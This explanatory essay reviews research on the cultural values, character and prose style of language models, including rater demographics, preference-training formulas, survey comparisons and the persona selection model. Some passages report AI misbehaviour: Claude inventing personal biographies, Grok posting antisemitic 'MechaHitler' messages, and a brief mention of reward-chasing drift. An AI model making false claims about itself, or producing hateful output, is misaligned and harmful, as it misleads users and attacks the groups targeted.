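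The shared-space explanation fits more of the evidence. The logit lens can only express a vector as words from the vocabulary, so it would show "flower" for a shared concept whose vector was closest to the English word. English also seems to be privileged in this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the shared features connect more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones. Even some of the results from Schut and colleagues fit, since they could blend the vectors for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, for example, without losing much accuracy.

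Steering vectors made from English sentences work better than those made from other languages, which is the best evidence that models use English as a pivot. In a language-neutral space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. But models process English best, so English sentences may produce cleaner vectors, which would also explain the result.

On either reading, the special position of English comes from training and isn't inevitable. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong et al., 2024) studied models trained heavily on Japanese, and Schut and colleagues summarise it as finding that these models' internal representation space is centred on Japanese.

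Which reading is right matters most for words that have no English equivalent. If models strictly pivot through English, they would reduce the Indonesian *malu* to "shame", while a shared space could represent it separately. But these experiments mostly used words like "flower", "animal" and "small", which have close equivalents in all the languages tested. Barkin's chatbots could define *malu* properly, so they had not lost its social meaning.

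### From English words to cultural content

An English-leaning representation does not by itself show that a model's answers reflect American values. English is also used in Indian newspapers and Nigerian novels, and English-speaking Americans disagree with one another. If researchers find the word "family" in a middle layer, they cannot tell from it whether the model will advise someone to obey their parents or to move out. Schut and colleagues suggest that an English-centred space could produce Western biases, but they did not test for any. A proper test would change only the model's internal language and check whether its advice changed.

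In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) looked for cultural content directly. They developed a method called Culturescope and applied it to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5. They asked each model a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday within Greece. They then took the internal vector behind the answer and inserted it into a second prompt, to make the model list related cultural items. The list for the Greek question included Rhodes and Crete, but also Istanbul.

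They used these lists to measure cultural flattening, the blending of one culture's distinctive features into another's. If an item k came up g times for a culture, and E times would be expected if the culture made no difference, its distinctiveness is

X = max(0, g − E)² / E

The flattening score from culture A to culture B adds up A's distinctiveness values for all the items that are also distinctive of B. The highest scores were mostly between neighbouring countries. For example, items distinctive of China also came up for South Korea, and items distinctive of Iran came up for Azerbaijan. The United States and Britain had few such links. However, the score is designed to give little weight to items that are common everywhere, so it could miss American influence that appears across all cultures.

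The evidence for Western dominance comes from a separate multiple-choice test. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones that were correct for other cultures. When the models made mistakes, they chose answers from "high-resource" cultures slightly more often than the other wrong answers. Qwen, for example, chose the high-resource answers 20 per cent of the time and the others 16 per cent. The models' attention, a measure of how strongly each part of the prompt feeds into the output, also favoured high-resource cultures. But Yu and colleagues counted Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico as high-resource, along with Spain, Britain and the United States. It is therefore misleading to describe this small preference for well-documented cultures as "Western".

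Little-documented places such as Assam and Ethiopia had weak links to other cultures in the models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of such cultures rather than to fairness, because the models also answered fewer questions about them correctly.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) looked for unused cultural knowledge inside 18 open models with up to about 34 billion parameters. It listed who fills each of 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Egyptian.

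Chelombitko and colleagues first gave each model a sentence with a figure's name and role, and trained a simple classifier called a probe to identify the figure's tradition from the model's internal vectors. At its best layer, the probe was right 79 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers asked the models in English to name the figure, only 26 per cent of the answers were correct. They conclude that models encode the cultural distinctions but lose them at the output stage. They also found that swapping internal vectors between prompts about two cultures changed the preferred name mainly when the swap was made in the last quarter of the layers, which supports this conclusion.

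The gap is less dramatic than it looks, partly because a classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 60 per cent. More importantly, the probe was given the name, while the model had to recall it. Many people could recognise Perun as a Slavic god but not name him if asked. When the models were given ten names to choose from, their average rose to 67 per cent, which suggests that much of the difficulty was recall.

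There is also little sign that the models defaulted to Western gods when asked about others. When a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its wrong answers started with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time, whereas a strong default would have produced a name such as Zeus repeatedly. In the multiple-choice test, the models did default to Greek gods, but mainly on Roman questions, where the Greek counterpart accounted for 49 per cent of errors. The models did better on Japanese figures (78 per cent) than on Roman ones (60 per cent).

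The language of the question affected which names the models could recall. They did 24 percentage points better on Greek mythology in English than in modern Greek, but 7 points better on Chinese mythology in Chinese. Chelombitko and colleagues think the pattern depends on which language most of the writing about a mythology is in. Tokenisation did not explain it, since the models' results were unrelated to how finely their tokenisers split each language. Counting an answer as correct if the model got it in either language raised the share of names recalled by 8 points, so the models could recall some names in only one of the two languages.

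## How human raters and written principles shape a model's values

Two earlier findings suggested that post-training is a source of models' values. Models gave more American answers after tuning, and assistants leaned further left than their base models. Post-training also gives a few people much more influence than pretraining does. Millions of people wrote the text GPT-3 learned from in pretraining, but about 40 contractors wrote the example answers and made the comparisons that turned it into an assistant.

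### How preference training amplifies a majority

In preference training, the reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If two answers have the same reward, raters should split evenly between them. If a's reward is one point higher than b's, about 73 per cent of raters should prefer a.

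Next, the developer trains the model to produce answers with high rewards. A model that only chased rewards could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer also penalises it for moving away from its earlier probabilities. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result under this rule gives each answer y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

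where p₀(y) is the answer's probability before preference training, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks whether to take a job far from their ageing parents. Before preference training, the model is equally likely to advise going or staying. If 73 per cent of raters prefer "go", the reward model scores it about 1 point higher than "stay". With β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, set at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "go" by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The model then advises going in 7.4/8.4, or 88 per cent, of its answers. It advises staying in only 12 per cent, although 27 per cent of raters preferred that advice.

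With β at 1, the output would have matched the raters' split, and with β at 0.25, "go" would have reached 98 per cent. Lowering the temperature follows the same arithmetic, but it can only strengthen an answer that is already ahead, whereas preference training can put a different answer in front. If "go" had started at 20 per cent, preference training would have raised it to 65 per cent.

The formula describes training that reaches its ideal end point, but real training usually stops well before then. For InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI set β to 0.02, which in theory would all but eliminate the less popular answer. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, which adds another term to the calculation. So the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

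The reward model also gives an answer the same score regardless of who is asking, unless the prompt contains some clue about the user and the raters took it into account. If Swedish raters prefer "go" and Egyptian raters prefer "stay", the score reflects how many of each the developer hired.

### Who the raters are

The raters for OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising text were "more likely to be White and American", according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The group described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) was quite different. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three quarters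 of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89 per cent had a university degree.

These percentages describe very few people, since 22 per cent is about four contractors. But they rule out the simple explanation that Californians rated the answers.

Californians had more influence over the rules. OpenAI's researchers chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements, wrote their instructions, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. In borderline cases, contractors were told to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Over 96 per cent of the prompts were in English. They came largely from OpenAI's customers, admitted from a waiting list that began with the company's own employees. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges all this, and states that the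 model was aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. A Bangladeshi contractor who applied the instructions conscientiously might have passed on more of the San Francisco researchers' preferences than her own.

The contractors still disagreed often. Two of them gave the same verdict on a pair of answers about 73 per cent of the time. This is the rate at which two contractors agreed, a different measure from the 73 per cent in the example above. If the contractors split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would be about 84 to 16. OpenAI paid only one contractor for most comparisons, so it could not see which questions divided the contractors.

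Less is known about later raters. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT have come without demographics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that OpenAI's feedback has become much more diverse, because by January 2024 users in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers. That figure doesn't show how many people in each country did so or how much weight OpenAI gave their feedback.

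Many raters are now language models. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied were trained on preference data generated by GPT-4. The values behind such ratings trace back to an older model and the people who trained it.

### How tuning changes opinions

The best-known evidence on how tuning affects models' opinions concerns only Americans. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of American adults. The questions covered subjects from guns to personal relationships. The study compared the probability that each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

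Their score accounts for the order of the options. To calculate it, they measure how far a model's probability would have to move along the scale to match a group's answers, divide that distance by the largest possible distance, and subtract the result from 1. On a four-point scale, if everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always gives the next option, "a fair amount", the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The table shows scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, an assistant from late 2022.

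| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Among these groups, the base model was closest to poorer and moderate Americans, and the tuned model was closest to liberals and people with high incomes. OpenAI's tuned models were also closer to people who were well educated and not religious. This profile fits the claim that models have a Californian worldview, though many people in Boston and Seattle share it. The tilt was not uniform, since text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion, and AI21's tuned model behaved much like a base model.

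The table also shows that the tuned model scored lower with every group, including liberals. Santurkar and colleagues traced this to the model typically putting more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, whereas even people of the same party disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent. The match was much closer when they compared the model's answers with the most common answer among liberals and moderates instead of the full spread. This is roughly what the formula predicts when training turns a majority preference into nearly all of the output.

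Part of the decline may come from the score itself, which favours models that spread their probability over the options. The highest scores across the political groups went to ada, a very small base model that may simply have done this without understanding the questions much. Other changes may also have contributed, because davinci and text-davinci-003 are not two stages of a single model.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to the tuned models resemble InstructGPT's contractors, but warn that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated the production models. The groups resemble the contractors in age and education but not in religion. Muslims were among the groups that the tuned models matched poorly, even though about a fifth of the surveyed contractors were from Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim. If the raters' own values had dominated, one would expect the models to match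 Muslims better. The researchers' instructions, or the educated English of the example answers, may have mattered more.

Ryan and colleagues extended the comparison beyond the United States, using models whose separate training stages were public. They selected 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered and measured how similar each model's answers were to each country's. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans before tuning, but 3.5 points closer to Americans afterwards. It was already slightly closer to Americans than to Jordanians, and tuning widened that gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points. The same gap for China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The other models changed in similar ways.

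These shifts are small. None of the models moved significantly toward the United States relative to Germany or Australia, so the results support the claim that tuning makes models more Western, but not particularly that it makes them more American.

### When a reward model's bias fails to spread

A reward model can have strong preferences that don't carry over to the model it trains. Ryan and colleagues tested this with Starling, an open reward model from 2023, and the chat model trained with it. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag. They answered each question with each of 181 countries and ranked the countries by Starling's rewards.

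Starling's overall ranking put the United States second, behind Morocco. For about 20 countries that Gallup had asked Americans to rate, the ranking closely matched American public opinion, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. Starling was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so it had apparently picked up American views of other countries without any human rater expressing them.

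But the chat model did not rank countries as Starling did. Its ranking was close to that of Mistral, its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preference training contained few or no questions of this kind, so the rewards did not change the answers. If that is right, an audit of a reward model can find biases that never reach users. The choice of training prompts would then matter as much as the choice of raters, because a preference about family duty, for example, can only spread to the model if the training includes something like a question about family duty.

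### What models learn from example conversations

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, comes before preference training. Two studies comparing the two stages found that supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect.

Ryan and colleagues tested how well models followed English from different countries. They used transcripts of Americans, Indians and Nigerians playing a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it. The models had to guess the word from the conversation. Mistral's base model was right about 8 per cent of the time for all three groups. After one version of supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy rose by 36.3 percentage points for American players, 27.9 for Nigerian players and 20.3 for Indian players. Across the models, a gap of about 1 point between varieties of English grew to as much as 17.1. Preference training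 then changed little.

The tuning helped everyone, Americans most of all. A small change to the examples can spread the benefit further. Tülu 2's developers meant to use English conversations, but 13.1 per cent were in other languages, mostly because the examples included chats that ChatGPT users had shared online. The model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. In a second test, finding answers in a passage, it got worse at Bengali, which had only 71 conversations among the examples.

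**A pull toward Japan**
The other study, *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026), examined which countries models write about when a question doesn't specify one. Its dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), was built for the study and covers 66 subjects, from mythology and table manners to labour and public health. A typical question asks which sacred texts people study, and the model can answer about any place.

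They asked the questions in 24 languages and tested eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next. Another model then listed the countries in each answer. In a manual check of 264 answers in four languages, that model had identified the country correctly 98 per cent of the time.

On average, 66 per cent of answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The figure was 31 per cent for questions in English and 83 per cent for questions in Assamese. This counts against the strong claim that models always default to the United States, because a model that did would have done so in Assamese too.

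The models mentioned the same few foreign countries most often. Excluding countries where a given language is official, they mentioned Japan an average of 577 times per language, the United States 414 times, India 197 times and China 170 times. Japan was the most frequently mentioned foreign country for five of the eight models and the United States for two, while Gemini mentioned them equally often. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, 2,893 times to 2,028.

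The order of countries depended on the language. Japan led the United States in Chinese, Spanish, French, German and Russian, but the United States led in Korean, Persian, Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. Models named an average of 157 different places in English but only 38 in Amharic, and the number rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84).

CROQ measures which cultures feature most prominently in a model's answers, and these can differ from the cultures whose assumptions the answers take for granted. Frequent references to Japan therefore don't show that a model has Japanese values. A model that uses a Kyoto tea ceremony to illustrate etiquette can still advise a user to set boundaries with her mother. Japan may be a popular example because so many people outside it write about it as a distinctive culture, in which case the choice might reflect a foreign enthusiast's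 view.

To find out when this preference appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open base models with their tuned versions, in English only. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each model spread its mentions across countries. The measure is 1 when every country a model names comes up equally often and approaches 0 when one country dominates. After tuning, the models named more countries on average (149, up from 116) but concentrated their mentions more on a few of them, and average entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65.

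They conclude that tuning sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States. Their figures support this much better for Japan. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in four, and the average rose from 299 to 343. The base models also failed to answer an average of 243 questions, compared with 13 for the tuned models, so the American share of the answers given hardly changed.

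Tuning made the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mention the United States less and China more. In the smallest model, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe tuning as a homogenising force that overrides a model's origin, but in Qwen it seems to have strengthened the influence of that origin as well as the pull toward Japan.

The most precise evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models whose developers release a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often three of them mentioned the two countries.

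| Model and country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo 2 7B, United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo 2 32B, United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B, Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| OLMo 3 7B, United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |

Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, and later training neither removed it nor added much. Base models need a different kind of prompt, with sample questions and answers to imitate, which complicates the comparison. But the tuned OLMo models still showed the main pattern when given that same prompt, so the format is unlikely to explain all of the change.

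This identifies the training stage responsible, but not the examples. Training details compiled by Ryan and colleagues show that many open collections of example conversations contain text written by ChatGPT or GPT-4. If one popular model favors Japan, models trained on its text could pick up the same preference, which would help explain why models from different companies share it. Researchers could test this by removing or replacing the examples that mention Japan and training the model again.

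### How Claude's answers compare with 90 countries

Human raters and example conversations influence a model's values indirectly, without anyone having to write those values down. Anthropic also writes values down openly in a constitution. An AI rater then does part of the human raters' work by judging the model's answers against a written principle, such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory".

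In March 2026, Pourdavood examined the results of this training. He chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ most, covering moral issues, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 each question five times, telling it to reply only with its choice, and compared its answers with national averages from 90 countries.

Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77, and Libya ranked last, at 0.28. The order near the top is uncertain because the confidence intervals for Germany and the United States overlap considerably, but the correlations for that group are clearly higher than those for Libya or Pakistan.

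Claude's position was also more extreme than its neighbours'. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough answers to calculate a confidence interval, the interval lay entirely outside the range of the 90 national averages. The table gives some examples.

| Question and scale | Claude Sonnet 4 | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| Sex before marriage is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–8.83 |
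| The death penalty is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Military takeover is part of democracy (1–11) | 1 | 2.87–8.58 |
| Incomes (1–10, low favours more equality) | 2 | 4.37–9.37 |

Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds. That is true of countries, but a single Dutch or Californian respondent could easily give all five of Claude's answers in the table. Claude scored 1.88 on the cultural map's self-expression axis, higher than any country but barely above Denmark's 1.87. It differs most clearly from a national population in how little its answers vary. It gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions.

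The survey instructions might have pushed Claude into opinions it would not otherwise give, so Pourdavood repeated the questions without a system prompt. Refusals rose from 15 to 44 per cent of responses, mostly on religion and on which groups Claude would accept as neighbours. On the 33 questions Claude answered both times, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98, and 25 were identical. The largest change was on prostitution, where Claude moved from 5 to 7, a more permissive answer.

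The system prompt therefore had a much larger effect on whether Claude answered than on what it answered. The test cannot show whether this also holds for the 22 questions that Claude always refused without the prompt. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered the original survey very similarly, with a correlation of 0.96. The values also stayed about the same in his separate advice experiment, whichever country the user named.

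### Whether the constitution is responsible

Pourdavood attributes the extremes to the wording of the principles. Many of them require the response that is "most" or "least" something, and he calls these maximising functions. Suppose an AI rater compares answers about homosexuality and must choose the least discriminatory. It will prefer a 10 to a 9, a 9 to an 8, and so on. The reward rises all the way up the scale because the principle sets no point at which an answer is tolerant enough. Human raters would include people who prefer a 6 or a 3, so their average preference could peak somewhere in the middle.

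The argument is plausible and predicts the right direction on tolerance and gender, but it explains the details less well. Claude rated divorce at about 8, prostitution at 5 and suicide at 3, so it did not go to the end of every scale. Its training also used conversations, which probably included few survey questions, if any. In the advice experiment, where Claude wrote several paragraphs, the model that coded its position never placed it above 9 on a ten-point scale. Pourdavood suspects that the coder avoided the ends of the scale. Another possibility is that Claude's survey answers were more extreme partly because they had to be one word.

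Models without a constitution of this kind also give extreme answers. GPT-4o was among the models that rated homosexuality 10 every time in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, and after training on human feedback, text-davinci-003 gave answers that almost always expressed approval of Joe Biden. As the formula for preference training shows, a majority among human raters can be enough to produce near-unanimous answers even without written principles, though such principles may strengthen the effect.

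The study does not compare Claude with a version trained the same way without the constitution, and Pourdavood acknowledges that he cannot separate the constitution's influence from that of the pretraining text or human feedback. Removing the system prompt leaves all three in place. A proper experiment would train identical copies of one model on different principles, for example with "most" and "least" replaced by "sufficiently", or with principles written in Jakarta or Lagos. If the copies gave the same survey answers, the constitution would be an unlikely cause.

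In the nearest existing experiment, a team including Anthropic researchers collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. According to Pourdavood, this model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own principles. This suggests that a constitution's content can affect a model. But because the experiment stayed within one country, it doesn't show that a constitution can shift a model's values from near Germany's to near Indonesia's.

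Pourdavood bases this argument on principles he quotes from the constitution that Anthropic published in May 2023. In January 2026, after both of the models he tested had been released, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer one. Anthropic describes the new constitution as written for its mainline, general-access models. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, so it can influence example conversations as well as the ranking of answers.

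Anthropic's new text acknowledges that people disagree about ethics. The newsletter writer rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, quotes its reference to "widespread human ethical disagreement" and its statement that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". Anthropic also writes that by good values it means care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

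An approach based on judgement is less likely to push every answer to the end of a scale, so the argument about "most" and "least" may apply less to newer versions of Claude. But a model still has to learn from examples what wise judgement looks like in a family quarrel. If those examples come mainly from educated English-speaking writers, recognising in principle that people disagree may change the model's tone more than its advice. Repeating the 55 questions on a model trained with the new text would be a simple first check.

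### The case for uniform advice

Even if the constitution causes Claude's uniformity, some people would call that a success. On a universalist view, a woman in Dhaka has the same claim to equality as a woman in Stockholm, and a model that advised her to be more deferential because of where she lives would be treating her worse. National averages are also a poor guide to individuals. Someone in Cairo who asks a chatbot about a gay son may be asking because he doubts his neighbours' views.

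Some critics of Anthropic want it to rely more on universal principles. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that the company tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2023 principles already drew on that declaration, which Pourdavood sees as part of a Western liberal tradition. On his view, the proposal would strengthen the commitment to that tradition, while a universalist would see it as protecting users from the shifting opinions of one company's staff.

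The two sides are closer on practical advice than this suggests. Pourdavood wants Claude to help people deal with their actual circumstances, without asking it to endorse harmful practices. A universalist can apply the same values everywhere and still accept that the safest way to support a gay son is different in Egypt and in Sweden, because the law and the likely reaction of relatives are different.

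They differ on questions where no one's rights are clearly at stake, such as how much an adult child owes to ageing parents. An appeal to human rights is a strong defence of Claude's answers on women's equality, but a much weaker defence of its 10 on sex before marriage or its 2 on incomes, since people can accept the whole Universal Declaration and still disagree about both.

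## The assistant's default character and prose style

Claude took a strongly liberal view of both sex before marriage and income equality, although nothing in the Universal Declaration links the two. People often hold these two opinions together, so the opinions also often appear together in what people write. A model could have learned them together, as parts of one character.

That is the reasoning behind the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. A persona is any character a model plays when it writes, including its default assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit earlier writers with the main ideas.

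### How a model settles on a character

A base model predicts text better if it accounts for who is writing. If a post begins "Mum's flat in Leeds is freezing and", the writer is probably British and may go on to complain about the landlord. The model should therefore give "boiler" a higher probability than "furnace", and British spellings a higher probability than American ones. By training on a vast number of such predictions, it learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters.

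Developers turn this ability into a chatbot by formatting a conversation as a script between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's lines. A base model can already do this when given a few sample conversations. At that stage the assistant's character is not yet fixed, and it could be rude as easily as helpful.

Post-training narrows the possibilities. *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about the assistant. Characters who would probably give the trained answer become more likely, and characters who probably would not become less likely. In symbols:

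P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

An invented example shows how this can affect traits that nobody trained. Suppose the assistant has a 10 per cent chance of being a Bay Area software engineer and a 90 per cent chance of being a retired teacher from Ohio. Each training answer is 1.5 times as likely to come from the engineer as from the teacher, perhaps only because of its vocabulary. Ten such answers multiply the odds on the engineer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the engineer's probability to 87 per cent. If 40 per cent of such engineers but only 5 per cent of such teachers would name a craft beer as their favourite, the chance that the assistant names one rises from 8.5 per cent to about 35 per cent, though none of the ten answers mentioned beer.

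Real training adjusts a model's weights in small steps and need not follow this formula closely, but some experiments have produced the kind of spillover it predicts. Marks and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. Afterward, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of American states as 38. Another model was trained on written descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training had included no examples of German replies.

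There is also some evidence that the assistant resembles therapists, consultants and coaches. *The Assistant Axis* reports a direction in the internal vectors of several models that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant role. According to Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, the direction was already present in base models, where it pointed toward those professions. The Gopher filter mostly kept websites from much the same professions. If a helpful assistant most closely resembles a therapist, it may pick up the way therapists talk, and perhaps their advice about boundaries, without any rater asking for either.

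The theory could also explain why tuning seems to make models more Western, even though only about a sixth of InstructGPT's surveyed contractors were American. Raters in Manila or Dhaka may have preferred answers that were patient, tolerant and well organised. If most of the people who write that way in the pretraining text are educated Americans, the model would learn to play an educated American.

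Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. They warn that the internal evidence may make the theory look stronger than it is, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns formed later. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, adds that assistants may become less like human characters as post-training increases, and that post-training increased substantially during 2025. The theory is also very flexible, because post-training leaves a range of possible characters and almost any odd answer can be attributed to one of them after the fact.

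### The Berkeley argument

The AI researcher Guive Assadi has used this reasoning to argue that Claude plays "an idealized liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley". When Assadi asked Claude about its tastes, its favourite books included *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, *The Remains of the Day* and *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, and its dream cities were San Francisco, Kyoto and Amsterdam. Its preferred car was a Subaru Outback, and it liked Orval (a Belgian Trappist ale) and "a local craft IPA".

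Assadi also collected cases, some from Twitter, in which Claude made up personal details. In one, it said it had a Japanese wife who approved of a product from the supermarket Trader Joe's. In others, it claimed to have lived in San Francisco, to have divorced parents, or to be a philosophy professor. Assadi has never seen it claim to be a teenage mother, a long-haul truck driver or someone from rural Alberta.

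Assadi thinks Anthropic probably didn't train any of this deliberately. Anthropic wanted Claude to be helpful, curious and undogmatic, and the model filled in other traits that usually accompany these. The vocabulary of the training texts would have contributed. A text that tells Claude to value "human flourishing" is also evidence about its author, because people who use that phrase differ from people who speak of "the improvement of mankind". On this account, even a constitution that avoided every disputed question could give a model its authors' outlook through their choice of words.

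A failure at another company gives the mechanism some support. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. Its system prompt had told it to be "maximally based" ("based" is a term of praise in right-wing internet slang). Assadi gave the base model of Llama 3.1 part of that prompt and dialogues adapted from replies to a post in which Musk had asked for "divisive facts". The names of the chatbot and the company were changed. The model produced similar answers. Many of the dialogues were extreme, so the experiment can't show how much the word "based" contributed.

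The evidence about Claude is much weaker than the evidence for the general mechanism. The invented biographies are a collection of memorable quotations, with no count of the conversations in which Claude invented nothing or something duller. They are also inconsistent, with Claude claiming both to live in Thailand and to be Italian-American. Assadi acknowledges that Claude's stated tastes vary considerably between runs. All the examples come from one family of models.

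Assadi is a longtime Berkeley resident, so may notice signs of Berkeley more readily than signs of Boston. One of the details is that Claude kept suggesting Caffè Strada, Assadi's favourite café, but it did so while discussing a story set in Berkeley, where a Berkeley café is a natural suggestion.

Much of the list would suit an educated person in many other places. Claude's favourite musicians included Pink Floyd, Radiohead and Björk, who are British or Icelandic, and the first two beers it named were German and Belgian. Two of its favourite films, *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Godfather*, have long ranked at or near the top of IMDb's user ratings, so Claude may have given the most common answer online. Kyoto, *Spirited Away* and the Japanese wife might be part of the wider bias toward Japan that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found in models from several countries. That leaves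 San Francisco, the Subaru and Trader Joe's as American details, and only San Francisco points to a particular region.

### What a controlled test would need

A fair test would fix the questions in advance, ask models from several companies each question hundreds of times, and count every answer. It would also put the same questions to professionals in the Bay Area, graduates elsewhere in the United States, and secular graduates in cities such as London and Amsterdam.

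Researchers could then weight each answer by how well it separates these groups. Suppose 15 per cent of Bay Area professionals and 10 per cent of graduates in Boston would choose a Subaru Outback. If a model chose one, the evidence would favour the Bay Area by only 1.5 to 1. If the figures were 10 per cent and 1 per cent, it would favour the Bay Area by 10 to 1. A list of tastes can look very Californian even when almost every answer on it is weak evidence, like the Subaru.

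Researchers would have to run a training experiment to test the cause. They could train two copies of a model on conversations that are identical except that one set uses "human flourishing" and the other "the improvement of mankind", then ask both copies about cars, beer and holidays. If Assadi is right, their tastes should differ. If their tastes are the same, they probably come from somewhere else, such as common answers on the web or the output of older chatbots.

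### The grammar of the default style

The assistant's prose is easier to measure than its character. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took thousands of English texts, from podcasts and television scripts to academic articles. They gave models about 500 words of each text and asked for another 500 in the same style and tone, then compared the result with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3.

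The table shows how often GPT-4o used some of these features for every time the human authors did.

| Feature | Example | Rate compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left early, *hoping to avoid traffic*." | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he apologised* surprised her." | 2.6 |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Two words or phrases joined by "and" | "clear and simple" | 1.9 |
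| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken." | about 0.5 |

Some words differed from human usage far more than the grammar did. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its passages. These words are ordinary enough in a novel, but GPT-4o also used them in genres where readers would not expect them.

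Llama 3's base models used most stylistic features at close to human rates, while its tuned models had similar habits to GPT-4o. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the style comes from post-training and not simply from the mix of pretraining text. They could not tell which part of the tuning was responsible, because the companies do not publish enough about how they tune their models.

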